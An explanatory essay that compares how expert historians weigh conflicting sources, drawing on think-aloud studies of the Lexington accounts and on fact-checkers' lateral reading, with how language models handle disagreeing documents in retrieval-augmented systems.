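# Do language models reason about conflicting sources the way expert historians do?

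## What is being compared: reading like a historian and answering from retrieved documents

Historians often work from documents that contradict each other. They usually ask who wrote each document, when and why, and whether anyone else could have known the same thing independently. Language models now face a similar task in search assistants, which fetch documents in response to a question and may find that they disagree. Since 1991, education researchers have studied how historians handle such conflicts. Computer scientists began studying the same question about language models roughly thirty years later.

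The fight at Lexington, Massachusetts, a case many history teachers use, shows how sources can conflict. On 19 April 1775, British troops marching from Boston to Concord met a company of militia on the town common, and the shooting there began the American Revolutionary War. The Center for History Education at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), reprints several participants' accounts, two of which disagree about who fired first. Six days after the fight, Nathaniel Mulliken and 33 other militiamen swore before three justices of the peace that the British troops had fired on them while they were dispersing with their backs turned, and that, to their knowledge, none of them had fired before that. Jeremy Lister, the youngest British officer present, wrote in 1782 that the militia stood in regular order, seemed unwilling to disperse, "gave us a fire" and ran behind a wall, and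 that the troops shot back only after that.

*On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) drew on a think-aloud study in which historians read documents about this same battle and said what they were thinking as they read. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) lists the three habits that came out of that research, and later studies have kept their names.

- *Sourcing* means considering who made a document, when, for whom and why, and reading its content in that light. Joseph Warren, president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress, collected eyewitness depositions after the fight and sent them to Benjamin Franklin in London for circulation among members of Parliament, so a careful reader takes a deposition like Mulliken's as part of a case that one side was putting to the other.
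- *Corroboration* means checking a claim against other documents that could know it independently. Major John Pitcairn, who gave the orders that Lister followed, reported a week after the fight that the militia had fired first, wounding a soldier and hitting Pitcairn's horse. Lister has the wounded soldier and the horse too, but had seven years in which to hear the major's version.
- *Contextualization* means placing a document in the time, place and circumstances of its making. In April 1775 nobody had declared war, and whichever side had fired first would carry the blame for starting one. By 1782 Britain had all but lost.

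The Delaware Department of Education (2023) has teachers ask pupils who have read the witness accounts whether they now know who fired the first shot, and the expected answer is no.

### Provenance, reliability and bias

*Provenance* is where a document or claim came from, including any earlier report it was copied from. The National Archives can supply a detailed provenance for the deposition of John Parker, the militia's captain: the date, the Massachusetts State Papers, the Papers of the Continental Congress, a record group and an identifier. *Reliability* is how far a reader can trust a document on a given question. *Bias* is the author's leaning, whether from interest, loyalty or belief.

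A document's provenance can be clear even when its bias and reliability are hard to judge. Edward Gould, a wounded British lieutenant held by the colonists at Medford, also swore a deposition. Its provenance is clear enough, but its bias is hard to guess, because Gould had reason both to defend his regiment and to please his captors. He could not say which side fired first, but he testified that the British troops rushed forward shouting before the firing began. Testimony that reflects badly on a witness's own side is usually considered more reliable, though a prisoner might have had reasons to offer it.

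A biased document can be excellent evidence for some questions. Marino (2022), in *Rethinking Historical Thinking*, gave ten misleading sources on the 1917 Battle of Passchendaele to two specialists on the war, fourteen history doctoral students from other fields and fourteen high-school students on an advanced research course. One source was a British Army dispatch that presented the battle as a success. The specialists and many of the doctoral students had little faith in it as an account of the fighting, but proposed using it as evidence of how the High Command wanted the public to see the battle. Most of the high-school students could name what was wrong with a source, but few could find any use for it beyond summarizing its contents. Marino told all the participants to explain why each source might be misleading, so the study shows what readers do with a flawed source but not whether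 they would have spotted the flaw unprompted. By the same reasoning, Mulliken's deposition is very good evidence of what Massachusetts wanted Parliament to believe.

Historians also learn from what documents reveal by accident. The historian Arthur Marwick, in a passage reproduced as *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony*, distinguishes what an author meant to convey from what the author took for granted but later historians find useful. For example, Mulliken's men mention in passing that a drumbeat called the company together. They had no obvious reason to invent that detail, even if one doubts their account of the shooting.

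Some educators doubt that historians rate documents for trustworthiness at all. A 2011 post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, *"Original Historical Sources" rather than primary or secondary*, reproduces a list of "myths" about sources from a 2005 article by Keith Barton. One of these myths is that historians use sourcing to evaluate bias and reliability. For Barton, the worth of a source depends on the investigation. George Washington's letters are primary evidence of what he thought about the British treatment of prisoners of war, but only secondary evidence of the treatment itself. If Barton and Marino are right, a student or model that gives each document a trust score and discards the low-scoring ones is doing something historians rarely do.

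### What reaches a language model

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software splits the documents into passages, or "chunks", and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, a search component selects the chunks that match it best, and a further step may reorder or trim them. The model then receives the remaining chunks with the question and writes its answer.

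Search often matches passages to a question by meaning. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide says this kind of search can return a passage that shares few or no keywords with the question. If the question is who fired first at Lexington, Mulliken and Lister should both score well, but Emerson's "Concord Hymn", an 1837 poem about the shot heard round the world, might too. Similarity of meaning has nothing to do with whether the author was on the common that morning.

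How much the model learns about the origin of each passage depends on what the developer kept. A *source label* is the name, address or description of an origin attached to a document shown to a model, and some systems have none. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the software records which document each chunk came from, but the prompt template has slots only for the chunk text and the question, so the record has no separate place in the prompt. The template includes an instruction to declare the answer undeterminable if the context is insufficient, but none for context that is ample and contradictory.

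Other systems keep somewhat more. The standard pipeline that *LARAG* (2026) takes as its baseline stores a source file and an identifier with each chunk. Anthropic's *Search results* documentation requires developers who supply their own documents to give a title and an address or identifier. In a sample response from the OpenAI developer forum thread *Vector Store Search API endpoint, the missing documentation*, each result has a filename and a match score, and the author and date appear as extra attributes of the file. For the open web, Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists an address, a title and the date when the site was last updated, but no author field. That date could mislead when the document is old. For example, a teaching page that reprints Lister's 1782 text and was last edited in 2010 would be dated 2010.

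Splitting a document into chunks can separate an account from the details that identify its source. On the UMBC worksheet, the line that identifies Lister and gives the year 1782 comes after his narrative, and the line about the 34 sworn militiamen sits between the two accounts. A split in the wrong place would leave Lister's account anonymous or put it directly under the line about the militiamen. *Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026) describes the same problem with scholarly books. Conversion to plain text can lose page numbers, chunking can separate footnotes from the main text, and one index may mix several editions. Jing argues for a standard and does not measure how often this happens.

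Restoring some of the lost information can help, at least with the search. The baseline index in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) held bare paragraphs from research papers, and the search found 30.6% of the paragraphs needed. Adding each paper's title to its paragraphs raised that figure substantially, and every model tested then gave better answers to the answerable questions. The gain came from finding the right passage, so it doesn't show whether a model treats a title as a reason for trust or distrust.

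An accurate label can also fail to show where a document's claim originated. The UMBC worksheet took its text of Lister from another teaching site, Historical Scene Investigation. If a search returned both pages, they would share one *evidence root*, the original report or record from which one or more documents derive their claim. Counting the pages as confirming each other would be *false corroboration*. Mulliken poses a similar risk because 34 men signed a single text.

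In newer systems the model has more control over what it reads. Tang and colleagues distinguish fixed pipelines from agents, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Such a model could look Lister up, and it could practice *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to learn from other sites who is behind it. With recent versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can also write code that filters the search results before they enter its input.

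This complicates the comparison with historians, who were given every document's attribution in the classic studies. A model that never received the name or the date can only work from hints in the text, such as Lister's "we", which plainly refers to the British. When such a model ignores provenance, the cause may be how the pipeline was built.

### Conflict between documents and conflict with memory

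Mulliken and Lister in the same input are an example of *conflict between documents*, in which two or more documents give incompatible answers. In a *conflict with memory*, a document in the input contradicts what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that a common cause is that the facts have changed since training. A model trained before an election may have the old mayor's name in memory while the news article in its input names the new one. Researchers mostly call these two kinds "inter-context" and "context-memory" conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists a third kind, which involves no documents, in which a model gives different answers to the same question when it is worded differently.

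The two kinds of conflict call for different skills. A model choosing between an article and its own memory has to judge whether what it learned is out of date, while choosing between Mulliken and Lister requires comparing two witnesses, as historians do. The two are hard to tell apart when the event is famous, because a model was probably trained on many accounts of Lexington and may answer from those while appearing to weigh the documents.

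The two fields also picture disagreement differently. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), summarizing the standard classification, lists three sources of conflict between documents as noise, outdated material and deliberate misinformation. In each case one document is defective, and a good reader finds it and sets it aside. The Lexington accounts do not fit this classification, because both come from men who were there and had an interest in the outcome, and each may have reported honestly what he saw.

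### Three questions in one

The question of whether language models reason about conflicting sources the way expert historians do is too broad to test as it stands. It contains at least three narrower questions, and a model could match historians on one but not the others.

Human experts can judge whether a model reaches the conclusions a historian would by marking its answers as they mark students' essays. The right conclusion may be that the sources don't settle the question. For example, when asked who fired first at Lexington, a model that explained why the accounts leave the matter open would do better than one that confidently named a side. But even the better answer is weak evidence about the model's method, because the model could have learned from its training data that historians regard the question as unresolved.

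The natural way to test whether models use the same cues is to keep a document's text fixed and change one fact about its origin. A historian's confidence in Lister's narrative should shift if it is dated 1775 instead of 1782, or attributed to a bystander with no side in the fight. If a model's answer does not change at all, the model was not using the date or the author, however often it mentions them.

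Models may not use those cues for the same reasons historians do. A model might prefer Mulliken's account because the men swore to it within a week while Lister waited seven years, because 34 names look like 34 confirmations, or because the deposition came first in the input. Only the reason about timing would satisfy a historian, and the answer alone does not show which reason the model used. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a text in which they work through the problem before answering, but the trace may leave out what influenced the answer. Think-aloud studies have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because they capture only the thoughts that a historian puts into words. With models, researchers can also measure what happens inside the model as it reads.

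## Think-aloud studies of historians reading documents that disagree

The Lexington study had only sixteen participants, eight historians and eight high-school seniors. They thought aloud while they read documents about the battle and looked at pictures of it, as Wineburg reported in *Historical Problem Solving* (1991). His other 1991 paper, on the reading of historical texts, quotes them at length.

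The historians came from universities in the San Francisco Bay area. Six had doctorates and two were working on them. Half specialized in American history, and the rest included a medievalist and a specialist in Japanese history. Wineburg wanted students who knew a good deal of history, so he chose only seniors who had studied it for four years and could answer at least half of a set of questions that had stumped two-thirds of a national sample, as he describes in a 1992 article for the American Historical Association.

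Both groups read the same eight documents, which Cowgill and Waring (2017) reprint in full in *Historical Thinking*. The documents disagree about who fired first, and some of their writers were much closer to the event than others.

| Document | Date | Account of the first shot |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from Joseph Warren to the people of Great Britain | 26 April 1775 | The British fired first |
| Deposition of Mulliken and 33 other militiamen | 25 April 1775 | The British fired first, as the militia dispersed |
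| Diary of John Barker, a British lieutenant | 19 April 1775 | The militia fired one or two shots first |
| *London Gazette* report | 10 June 1775 | The militia fired first, from behind a wall and from buildings |
| Diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale | 21 August 1775 | Major Pitcairn believed the colonists fired first but did not see it |
| Narrative by Jeremy Lister, a British ensign | 1782 | The militia fired first |
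| *April Morning*, a novel by Howard Fast | 1961 | A shot came from somewhere out of sight |
| School textbook by Samuel Steinberg | 1963 | Mentions only a British volley |

Wineburg asked the participants to report their thoughts but not to explain how they had arrived at them. Their goal was to understand what had happened on Lexington Green that morning. Afterwards they chose the most accurate of three pictures and ranked the eight documents by trustworthiness.

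### Checking the author first

According to Wineburg, the historians looked at who had written a document before reading the text 98% of the time, and the students did so 31% of the time. How the historians used the names matters more than these figures, because a reader could look at a name and infer nothing from it.

One specialist in American history reached Lister's statement that the militia stood in "regular order" and remembered that an earlier document had also described their formation. He turned back to it, found that it was Fast's novel, burst out laughing and refused to count it as evidence. One of the students sensibly doubted the novel at first, saying that its details would be off, but by the last document his picture of the fight included details from it. Both readers had forgotten where a detail came from, but the historian checked before relying on it.

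The rankings show a similar gap, and they don't depend on what anyone said aloud. The historians' rankings correlated with one another at .65 on average and the students' at .14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All eight historians put Barker's diary first or second, and no student put it that high. Barker blamed the militia for the first shots, but he also made an admission that an officer had little to gain from inventing, that his own men charged without orders and were then too wild to hear any.

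The historians ranked Steinberg's textbook last, below the novel. In the textbook, a handful of farmers bar the way and stand their ground until the English fire a volley. Wineburg says this contradicts the eyewitnesses on both sides, which is a little too strong, since Lister also thought the militia were unwilling to disperse. The historians also objected to the wording. The medievalist pointed out that the author had put "rebels" in quotation marks, which implied that they weren't really rebels. The textbook calls the same men "embattled farmers" at the start of the passage and patriots by the end, and it calls their deaths an "atrocity". None of the students mentioned the quotation marks or the changing names.

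A student whom Wineburg calls Darrel had perfect grades and was taking Advanced Placement American History, a college-level course. He ranked the textbook as the most trustworthy document because it was "just reporting the facts". Two other students put it at or near the top. Wineburg thought textbooks were partly to blame. He cites a finding by Avon Crismore, a specialist in discourse analysis, that historians often hedge with words like "perhaps" and "suggest", while most textbooks hardly hedge at all.

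### Reading for subtext

In his cover letter for the depositions, Warren told British readers what to make of them. He called the shooting "ministerial vengeance" on Massachusetts for refusing, along with "her sister colonies", to submit to slavery, and then professed loyalty to the King. Wineburg calls what skilled readers find beneath a text like this its *subtext*. It consists of what the author wanted the words to achieve and what they give away about the author's own beliefs. The second part is much like Marwick's unwitting testimony.

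A historian of Native America who knew the colonial period well stopped at the phrase about sister colonies, remembered a book about how hard it had been to hold the colonies together, and took the phrase as an appeal to the other colonies for support. This reading depended on outside knowledge, because the letter is addressed to Britain and doesn't mention disunity. A specialist in seventeenth-century England relied less on outside knowledge. She noticed that Warren called the militiamen "inhabitants" and did not describe them as armed, and she paraphrased his message as "we are as innocent as lambs".

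The medievalist knew very little about the American Revolution. He answered a third of the questions on a short quiz about the period according to one of Wineburg's accounts, and fewer than a fifth according to the other. He still saw that the letter was meant to win over people in England, and that it blamed the government while expressing loyalty to the King. Two of the students scored higher on the quiz than one of the historians, so knowing more names and dates can't fully explain the difference in how students and historians read.

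Darrel also realized that Warren had a purpose, which few of the students did. But he knew that the colonies declared independence a year later and assumed they had planned it all along, so he read the professions of loyalty as hypocrisy. He considered the author's purpose, as a historian would, but judged it with hindsight, which is a failure of contextualization.

Wineburg concluded that the two groups differed mainly in their beliefs about what a document is. The students read to collect information, while the historians treated each document as something a person had written for a reason. This explains the medievalist's reading well. But the historians were also older and had spent years reading difficult prose for a living, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their beliefs from the effect of practice.

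The picture task showed that people can give the same answer for very different reasons. In one picture, the militia was on a hill above the green. The specialist in Japanese history chose it as the most accurate but warned that none of the documents mentioned a hill. A student chose the same picture because of the hill, reasoning that the militia would have wanted somewhere to hide.

### Teachers and students repeat the task

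Marino counts three later studies that reused the Lexington procedure exactly. Their participants were teachers, student teachers and high-school students, not historians, so the studies can show how these groups compare with Wineburg's eight historians but not whether other historians would have behaved the same way.

Cowgill and Waring ran a partial replication with seven social studies teachers and six students at a highly rated high school in the southeastern United States. The teachers had between one and thirty years' experience, but none currently taught the Revolution. The students had all passed the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes an essay based on documents.

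The teachers considered a document's origin before reading it only three times, and two of those were by the same teacher. The students never did. The instruction to read each document aloud may have encouraged everyone to begin at the top. But reading the attribution last misled one student, who took Lister for a colonist until he reached the end and saw that the author was a British officer. He then said he should have read the attribution first.

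The teachers did better once they had finished reading. Five of them, and two of the students, doubted the textbook because it was a textbook. One teacher traced the story in Stiles's diary back to Pitcairn, who had told a Mr. Brown, who had told Governor Sessions, who had told Stiles. The teacher called it "5th party", which overstates the number of steps but correctly treats the account as indirect. Stiles had a good reputation and wrote at the time of the events, but his account originated with Pitcairn, who had not seen the first shot.

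Both groups compared documents more readily than they checked authors, especially on who fired first and how many men were hurt. But comparing sources does not always prevent mistakes. Five of the six students chose an 1886 picture as the most accurate, and two of them said one reason was that it showed a bridge, as some of the documents did. The only bridges in the documents are in the *London Gazette* report, which places them beyond Concord, miles from Lexington, where the picture is set.

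The interview extracts are the best evidence in this replication, because little can safely be concluded from its numerical comparisons of teachers and students. The paper reports one difference between the groups as significant with a t value of 0.463, which is far too small for a sample of thirteen people.

### When experts know different amounts

Historians also read differently from one another. In *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, Wineburg (1998) gave two history professors seven documents about slavery and race and asked what light they shed on Lincoln's views. One had spent a career on Lincoln and the Civil War, while the other worked on a different part of American history and had not studied the period extensively since graduate school.

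The Lincoln specialist identified the main issues within four minutes and relied heavily on memory. About 61% of his comments supplied historical context, compared with 31% of his colleague's. The colleague was soon confused. He admitted to gaps in his knowledge or understanding 21 times, compared with the specialist's 7, and went back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with the specialist's 3.

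The colleague began to make progress 43 minutes in, when he read a text by John Bell Robinson, who argued that God had intended Africans to be slaves. This made him wonder what Lincoln had said about God and slavery. He turned back to a speech in which Stephen Douglas, Lincoln's opponent, claimed that Lincoln believed God guaranteed racial equality. Then he reread Lincoln's reply and saw that Lincoln had appealed to natural rights and the Declaration of Independence without mentioning God. One of Lincoln's letters did mention God, but only as making the worst conditions bearable. By the end, the colleague had reached roughly the interpretation the specialist had started with.

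Counting how often a reader uses each habit can therefore mislead as a measure of expertise. The specialist would look like the weaker historian on a count of cross-references, but he needed fewer because he already knew so much about the authors and their world. A reader without that knowledge has to work out more from the documents themselves. The second professor's skill lay in recognizing that he lacked it and not settling for his first impression.

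Less expert readers often settled on an interpretation. In an earlier study that Wineburg summarizes, fourteen college students training to be teachers read the same Lincoln documents. Some took Lincoln's words at face value. Others realized that the words needed a context but supplied a modern one, with speechwriters and spin doctors.

Gaea Leinhardt and Kathleen McCarthy Young reported in 1996 that historians also fitted documents into larger theoretical frameworks, such as feminism, Marxism or economic history. They did this most clearly with a familiar document they had chosen themselves. With an unfamiliar document from outside their specialty, they relied on general strategies like those in the Lexington study. Sourcing, corroboration and contextualization may therefore describe how historians read outside their specialty better than how they read for their own research.

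### Teaching the habits

Several education researchers have tried to teach students these habits, usually by having them judge how reliable documents are. According to Marino, Susan De La Paz had seventy eighth-graders check where documents came from and look for inconsistencies between them. Abby Reisman tried out a curriculum called Reading Like a Historian in five San Francisco high schools. *Document Based Lesson* describes the curriculum's lessons as a repeatable sequence of ordinary classroom activities such as lectures, seatwork and discussion.

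History News Network's *How to Teach Students to Think Like Historians* concludes from Reisman's work that the habits seem effective for teaching in secondary schools, especially with struggling readers. It adds that historians use other skills.

A later study repeated the Lexington task with ten students from a school that taught historical thinking in all its history courses. They sourced, corroborated and contextualized more often than the 1991 students had, even though their overall academic ability varied more. But they tended to sort documents into reliable and unreliable. They compared documents in pairs and seldom asked what story emerged from all eight together. For context, they relied on whatever facts they could recall. They had learned the steps without quite adopting the historians' view of what documents are. This suggests that such teaching can leave out that view, and a test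 that only counted the steps would not have shown the gap.

### How good a standard is it?

The eight historians show that a specialist in another field can read unfamiliar documents shrewdly, but they are too few to establish how often historians in general do so. They had trained at only four universities (Wisconsin, Stanford, Berkeley and Harvard), and the 98% figure might be lower among historians trained elsewhere. The Lincoln study had only two professors, so it is better evidence of how experts can differ than of how most experts read.

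People also don't say everything they think, so a student who said nothing about the quotation marks around "rebels" may still have noticed them. Historians have had years of practice at talking about documents, so thinking aloud could make them seem more skilled than they are. Wineburg acknowledged that the technique is artificial and takes getting used to. In the Lincoln study he kept what the professors said while reading separate from what they recalled afterwards, because critics particularly doubt recollections.

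The experts also made mistakes. Stiles had written in his diary that Pitcairn believed "the peasants began", and two historians took the word as proof of snobbery. Wineburg checked the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that at the time "peasant" could simply mean someone who worked the land, though it could also be an insult. He thought the historians might have been reading Marx's peasants into an eighteenth-century diary. One of them, whom Wineburg had interviewed in a pilot, also mistook Stiles, a Congregationalist, for an Episcopalian. The historians' way of reading produced interesting hypotheses about the author, but they would have needed more evidence to confirm these.

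The task may also bear little resemblance to a historian's work. Wineburg concedes that historians don't find short excerpts laid out in order in an archive, each with a line explaining where it came from, and he compares the Lincoln task to a school examination. This is partly an advantage for a comparison with language models, because a model answering from retrieved passages also receives excerpts selected for it. But the historians in these studies always had an attribution to look at. Historians later did much worse when judging unfamiliar websites, where they had to find out for themselves who was behind the page.

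The most serious objection is to the trustworthiness ranking. Marino quotes Peter Seixas, a researcher in history education, who noted that studies of historical thinking often treat controlling for bias or reliability as the way to select useful sources. Marino thinks this leaves out how historians use unreliable sources. Leinhardt and Young had already allowed for such uses by asking historians to judge a document's usefulness as well as its reliability.

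In Marino's study of the Battle of Passchendaele, one graduate student said that the 1934 memoirs of David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister during the battle, were better evidence about the early 1930s than about the fighting. In them, Lloyd George blamed the army's commander for the failed battle and made himself sound powerless to stop it. General Hubert Gough, who led the first attack, wrote a self-serving account that another graduate student called unreliable about the war but very reliable about "narratives" of the war. Participants also proposed using a poem, a painting and a novel as evidence of how Europeans tried to make sense of the war afterwards.

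The same reasoning applies to the documents at the bottom of the Lexington ranking. Steinberg's textbook, though poor evidence of what happened in 1775, is excellent evidence of what American schools taught in 1963. Fast's novel could help a historian studying how Americans imagined the Revolution during the Cold War. These documents ranked low because of the question Wineburg asked, and a different question could reverse the ranking.

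One reasonable reply is that Wineburg told his participants to work out what had happened at Lexington, and some documents are better than others for that purpose. Rosalyn Ashby, Peter Lee and Denis Shemilt, whom Marino cites in support, hold that a source's reliability depends on how well it can answer a particular question, so sources can still be ranked once the question is fixed. Another reply is that the historians' spoken comments went well beyond ranking. They used Warren's letter as evidence of what he wanted from his readers, and Stiles's diary as evidence of what kind of man Stiles was, whether or not they judged him accurately.

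Marino's results also suggest that historians keep checking facts when they look for other uses for a source. The specialists and graduate students often explained how they would verify a claim against other evidence, while none of the high-school students did. To use Lloyd George's memoirs as evidence of how he protected his reputation, a historian first has to know that he had more power over the battle than he admitted. Historians therefore have to judge reliability even when they keep an unreliable source, but the ranking can't show how they then use it.

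## Where historians did worse than fact-checkers

Unlike the historians in the Lexington study, readers of an unfamiliar website often have only its owners' word for who is behind it. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) tested how historians handle this.

Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites while thinking aloud. The historians all had doctorates and taught at colleges or universities in California or Washington state. The fact-checkers worked for well-regarded news and political fact-checking organizations, and only one had a doctorate. Wineburg and McGrew included fact-checkers because they do much of their research on a screen, while most historians still do theirs in archives of print documents.

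Each session lasted about 45 minutes and had six tasks, of which the working paper reports three. At the start of each one, the researchers told participants they could do whatever they normally would, including opening new tabs and leaving the site. The study appeared in *Teachers College Record* two years after the working paper, as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019).

### Two organizations of pediatricians

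One task used two web articles about bullying. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organization, has labeled the College a hate group. The College's article advised schools not to build anti-bullying programs around any particular group of pupils, which can sound even-handed to a reader who doesn't know the College's views on homosexuality.

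Participants had up to five minutes for each site. They earned two points for a specific, correct description of the site, one for a vague or undecided answer, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two organizations were equally trustworthy. The table gives the average scores for this task and the two others.

| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
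| Judging the College's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who was behind minimumwage.com, before any prompt | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding who paid for a lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College.

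The historians averaged 0.7 on the College's site, with a reported standard deviation of 0.95. Only one set of scores fits these figures: three historians had full marks, one had a single point and six had none. Most of them did no better than a typical student, and a few did as well as the fact-checkers.

### Why close reading failed

Checker C, a fact-checker, left the College's page after eight seconds and searched for the organization's name on Google. Wikipedia's entry described a socially conservative group and explained the 2002 split. Checker C returned to the article 80 seconds into the task and stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out", which he now read as code for gay pupils and others likely to be bullied. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

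Wineburg and McGrew call his first step "taking bearings", which means finding out what site one is on before reading further, and he did it by lateral reading. The other fact-checkers worked much the same way, and on average they left the College's first page after about half a minute. Eight of the historians also left it, but at least five of those eight never investigated who was behind the College.

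Most of the historians instead read down the page, and much of what they saw there reassured them. The College had an official-sounding name, a logo and an address ending in .org. Its article had an abstract, a doctor's signature and a list of references, which seven of the ten historians mentioned. Historian L said approvingly that the references were all academic journals, not random items from Google News, but only six of the ten references were journal articles. Two were Yahoo News blogs, one was an online dictionary and one was the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian legal group.

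The historians did a kind of sourcing when they asked who had written the article, what qualifications the author had and what evidence the article cited, but they took the answers from the College itself. Historian M trusted the article partly because an expert had written it and members of the College had reviewed it, which amounts to counting the College's opinion twice.

This is less of a danger in an archive, where the person who catalogued a letter seldom wrote it. Researchers can also learn the archive's history. According to the American Historical Association, the historian Lara Putnam argued in 2016 that search engines let historians reach a document without first learning about the collection or the institution that prepared it. Historians who rely on that background may not notice when it is missing.

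Two of the historians did notice signs of the College's agenda. Historian H left the first page after 20 seconds, found a link to the evangelical organization Focus on the Family among the College's resources, and guessed the agenda from that. Historian S searched for the College's name and found a headline about its reaction to a ruling on same-sex marriage. A historian's training evidently doesn't prevent lateral reading, but it didn't lead most of these historians to do it.

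### Following the money

The article on minimumwage.com argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food would cost more and jobs would be harder to find. The site described itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which called itself a nonprofit research organization. Neither site disclosed that both were the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

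All ten fact-checkers traced the site to Berman or his firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. The fact-checkers took an average of 51 seconds to reach the institute, and the historians took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Six of the historians got there only after the researchers told them that someone else was paying for the site.

Checker A read the institute's description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful". She searched for its name, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch. The entry called the institute a front group and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited and seen no sign of an office. She then followed the citation to a National Public Radio story. This took a little over two minutes. Opening the citation let her check the quotation, but it didn't independently confirm the claim about the office, because both pages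 relied on the same reporter's visit.

Historian K also tried to look elsewhere, but she typed the site's name with a space in the middle and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. After one more attempt, she returned to the site and began assessing its research. Poor search technique therefore explains some of the historians' trouble, but not all of it, since most of the students handled tabs and links easily and still scored lower.

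The last task began with a printed news story about nine California pupils who had sued the state over teacher tenure. Participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. For full marks, participants had to find his name in a well-established source, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, and confirm it in another.

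Among those who found Welch, students were fastest, averaging 1 minute and 42 seconds, and fact-checkers were slowest, averaging 2 minutes and 8 seconds. The fact-checkers spent longer on the search results before clicking, and they tended to avoid sites run by parties to the dispute. Historian N spent almost three minutes on a primary source, the original court brief, which never mentions Welch. Wineburg and McGrew point out that this would have been a reasonable way to begin a history of the case.

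The evidence that historians did worse is weaker for this task. Wineburg and McGrew report a significant difference between fact-checkers and students but none between fact-checkers and historians. They also give the same overall test statistic (27.5) for this task as for the College's site, which looks like a copying error.

The tasks may have favored fact-checkers. The scoring for minimumwage.com rewarded participants for discovering who was behind the site, so a historian who found a serious flaw in the argument about Denmark would have received no credit for it. Industry funding is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a claim about wages false. Participants also had little time. Wineburg and McGrew accept that everyone would have done better with an hour, but they reply that hardly anyone spends that long checking a website. They also warn that small samples can exaggerate differences.

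These objections make the exact size of the gap doubtful, but they explain little of the result on the bullying task. The historians could use the whole internet, yet six of them scored zero on a site whose background Checker C had found in under two minutes.

### Teaching people to leave the page

Several trials suggest that students can learn lateral reading in a few lessons, although many don't use it consistently afterwards. It therefore seems a fair standard for people who haven't spent years in a newsroom.

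*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students whose civics course included lateral reading with 94 who took the ordinary course. The taught students had three class sessions of instruction, three of practice and some homework. Both groups then judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph or a news story, and explained their reasoning. The taught students read laterally and reached the right conclusion on about one problem in four, though 39% of them didn't do so on any problem. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of success were about 36 times higher than the other students' (95% confidence interval 7 to 185), partly because the other students almost never succeeded.

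Students' accounts of their own habits were unreliable. Before the lessons, they said they made such checks between "sometimes" and "often" on average, but only 7% had read laterally and judged correctly on at least one problem. Brodsky and colleagues inferred what students did from their written explanations, so they may have missed searches that students didn't mention.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, McGrew and others, reports a larger trial with about 500 high-school students in an urban school district. Half of the students had six 50-minute lessons. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, says their scores doubled, while the education website Edutopia gives a gain of 71%, compared with 25% for students in ordinary government classes. Students who took the lessons still earned only half the possible points afterward.

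The effects look more modest across the whole field. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources. On average, taught groups outscored untaught ones by 0.42 standard deviations. The average difference was 0.55 for lateral reading and 0.42 for the historians' habits, but the evidence that lateral reading lessons work better than the other approaches is weak (p = .093). Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a small negative effect.

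Fendt and colleagues found larger effects on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). Getting people to look something up seems easier than getting them to draw the right conclusion from it.

The gains may not last, either. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomized trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. A lesson on lateral reading and a lesson on searching for evidence about a claim each produced small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. This doesn't show that people forgot what they had learned, because all the groups had improved by then, including the one with no lesson.

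### Which expert fits which task

To measure lateral reading in students, researchers had to change their tests. Many earlier studies had shown people screenshots or invented posts. *Measuring what matters* argues that such tests can't show whether somebody would leave a post to research its source, because the tests don't let people look elsewhere. Its own tasks used live websites. One asked ninth-graders about a climate website with fossil-fuel funding. The share of answers that showed an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% before a series of lessons to 61% afterwards, though there was no comparison group. Some students found the funding but wrongly concluded that a site with money from ExxonMobil must be credible.

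A language model that receives a fixed set of documents can't open a new tab, just as a student looking at a screenshot can't, so failing to do so isn't evidence about its judgment. The fair comparison is with historians in the Lexington study, who also had only the documents and what they already knew. Researchers can still test whether the model treats an organization's description of itself as a claim by an interested party and, if the set includes an outside account of the organization, whether the model uses that account.

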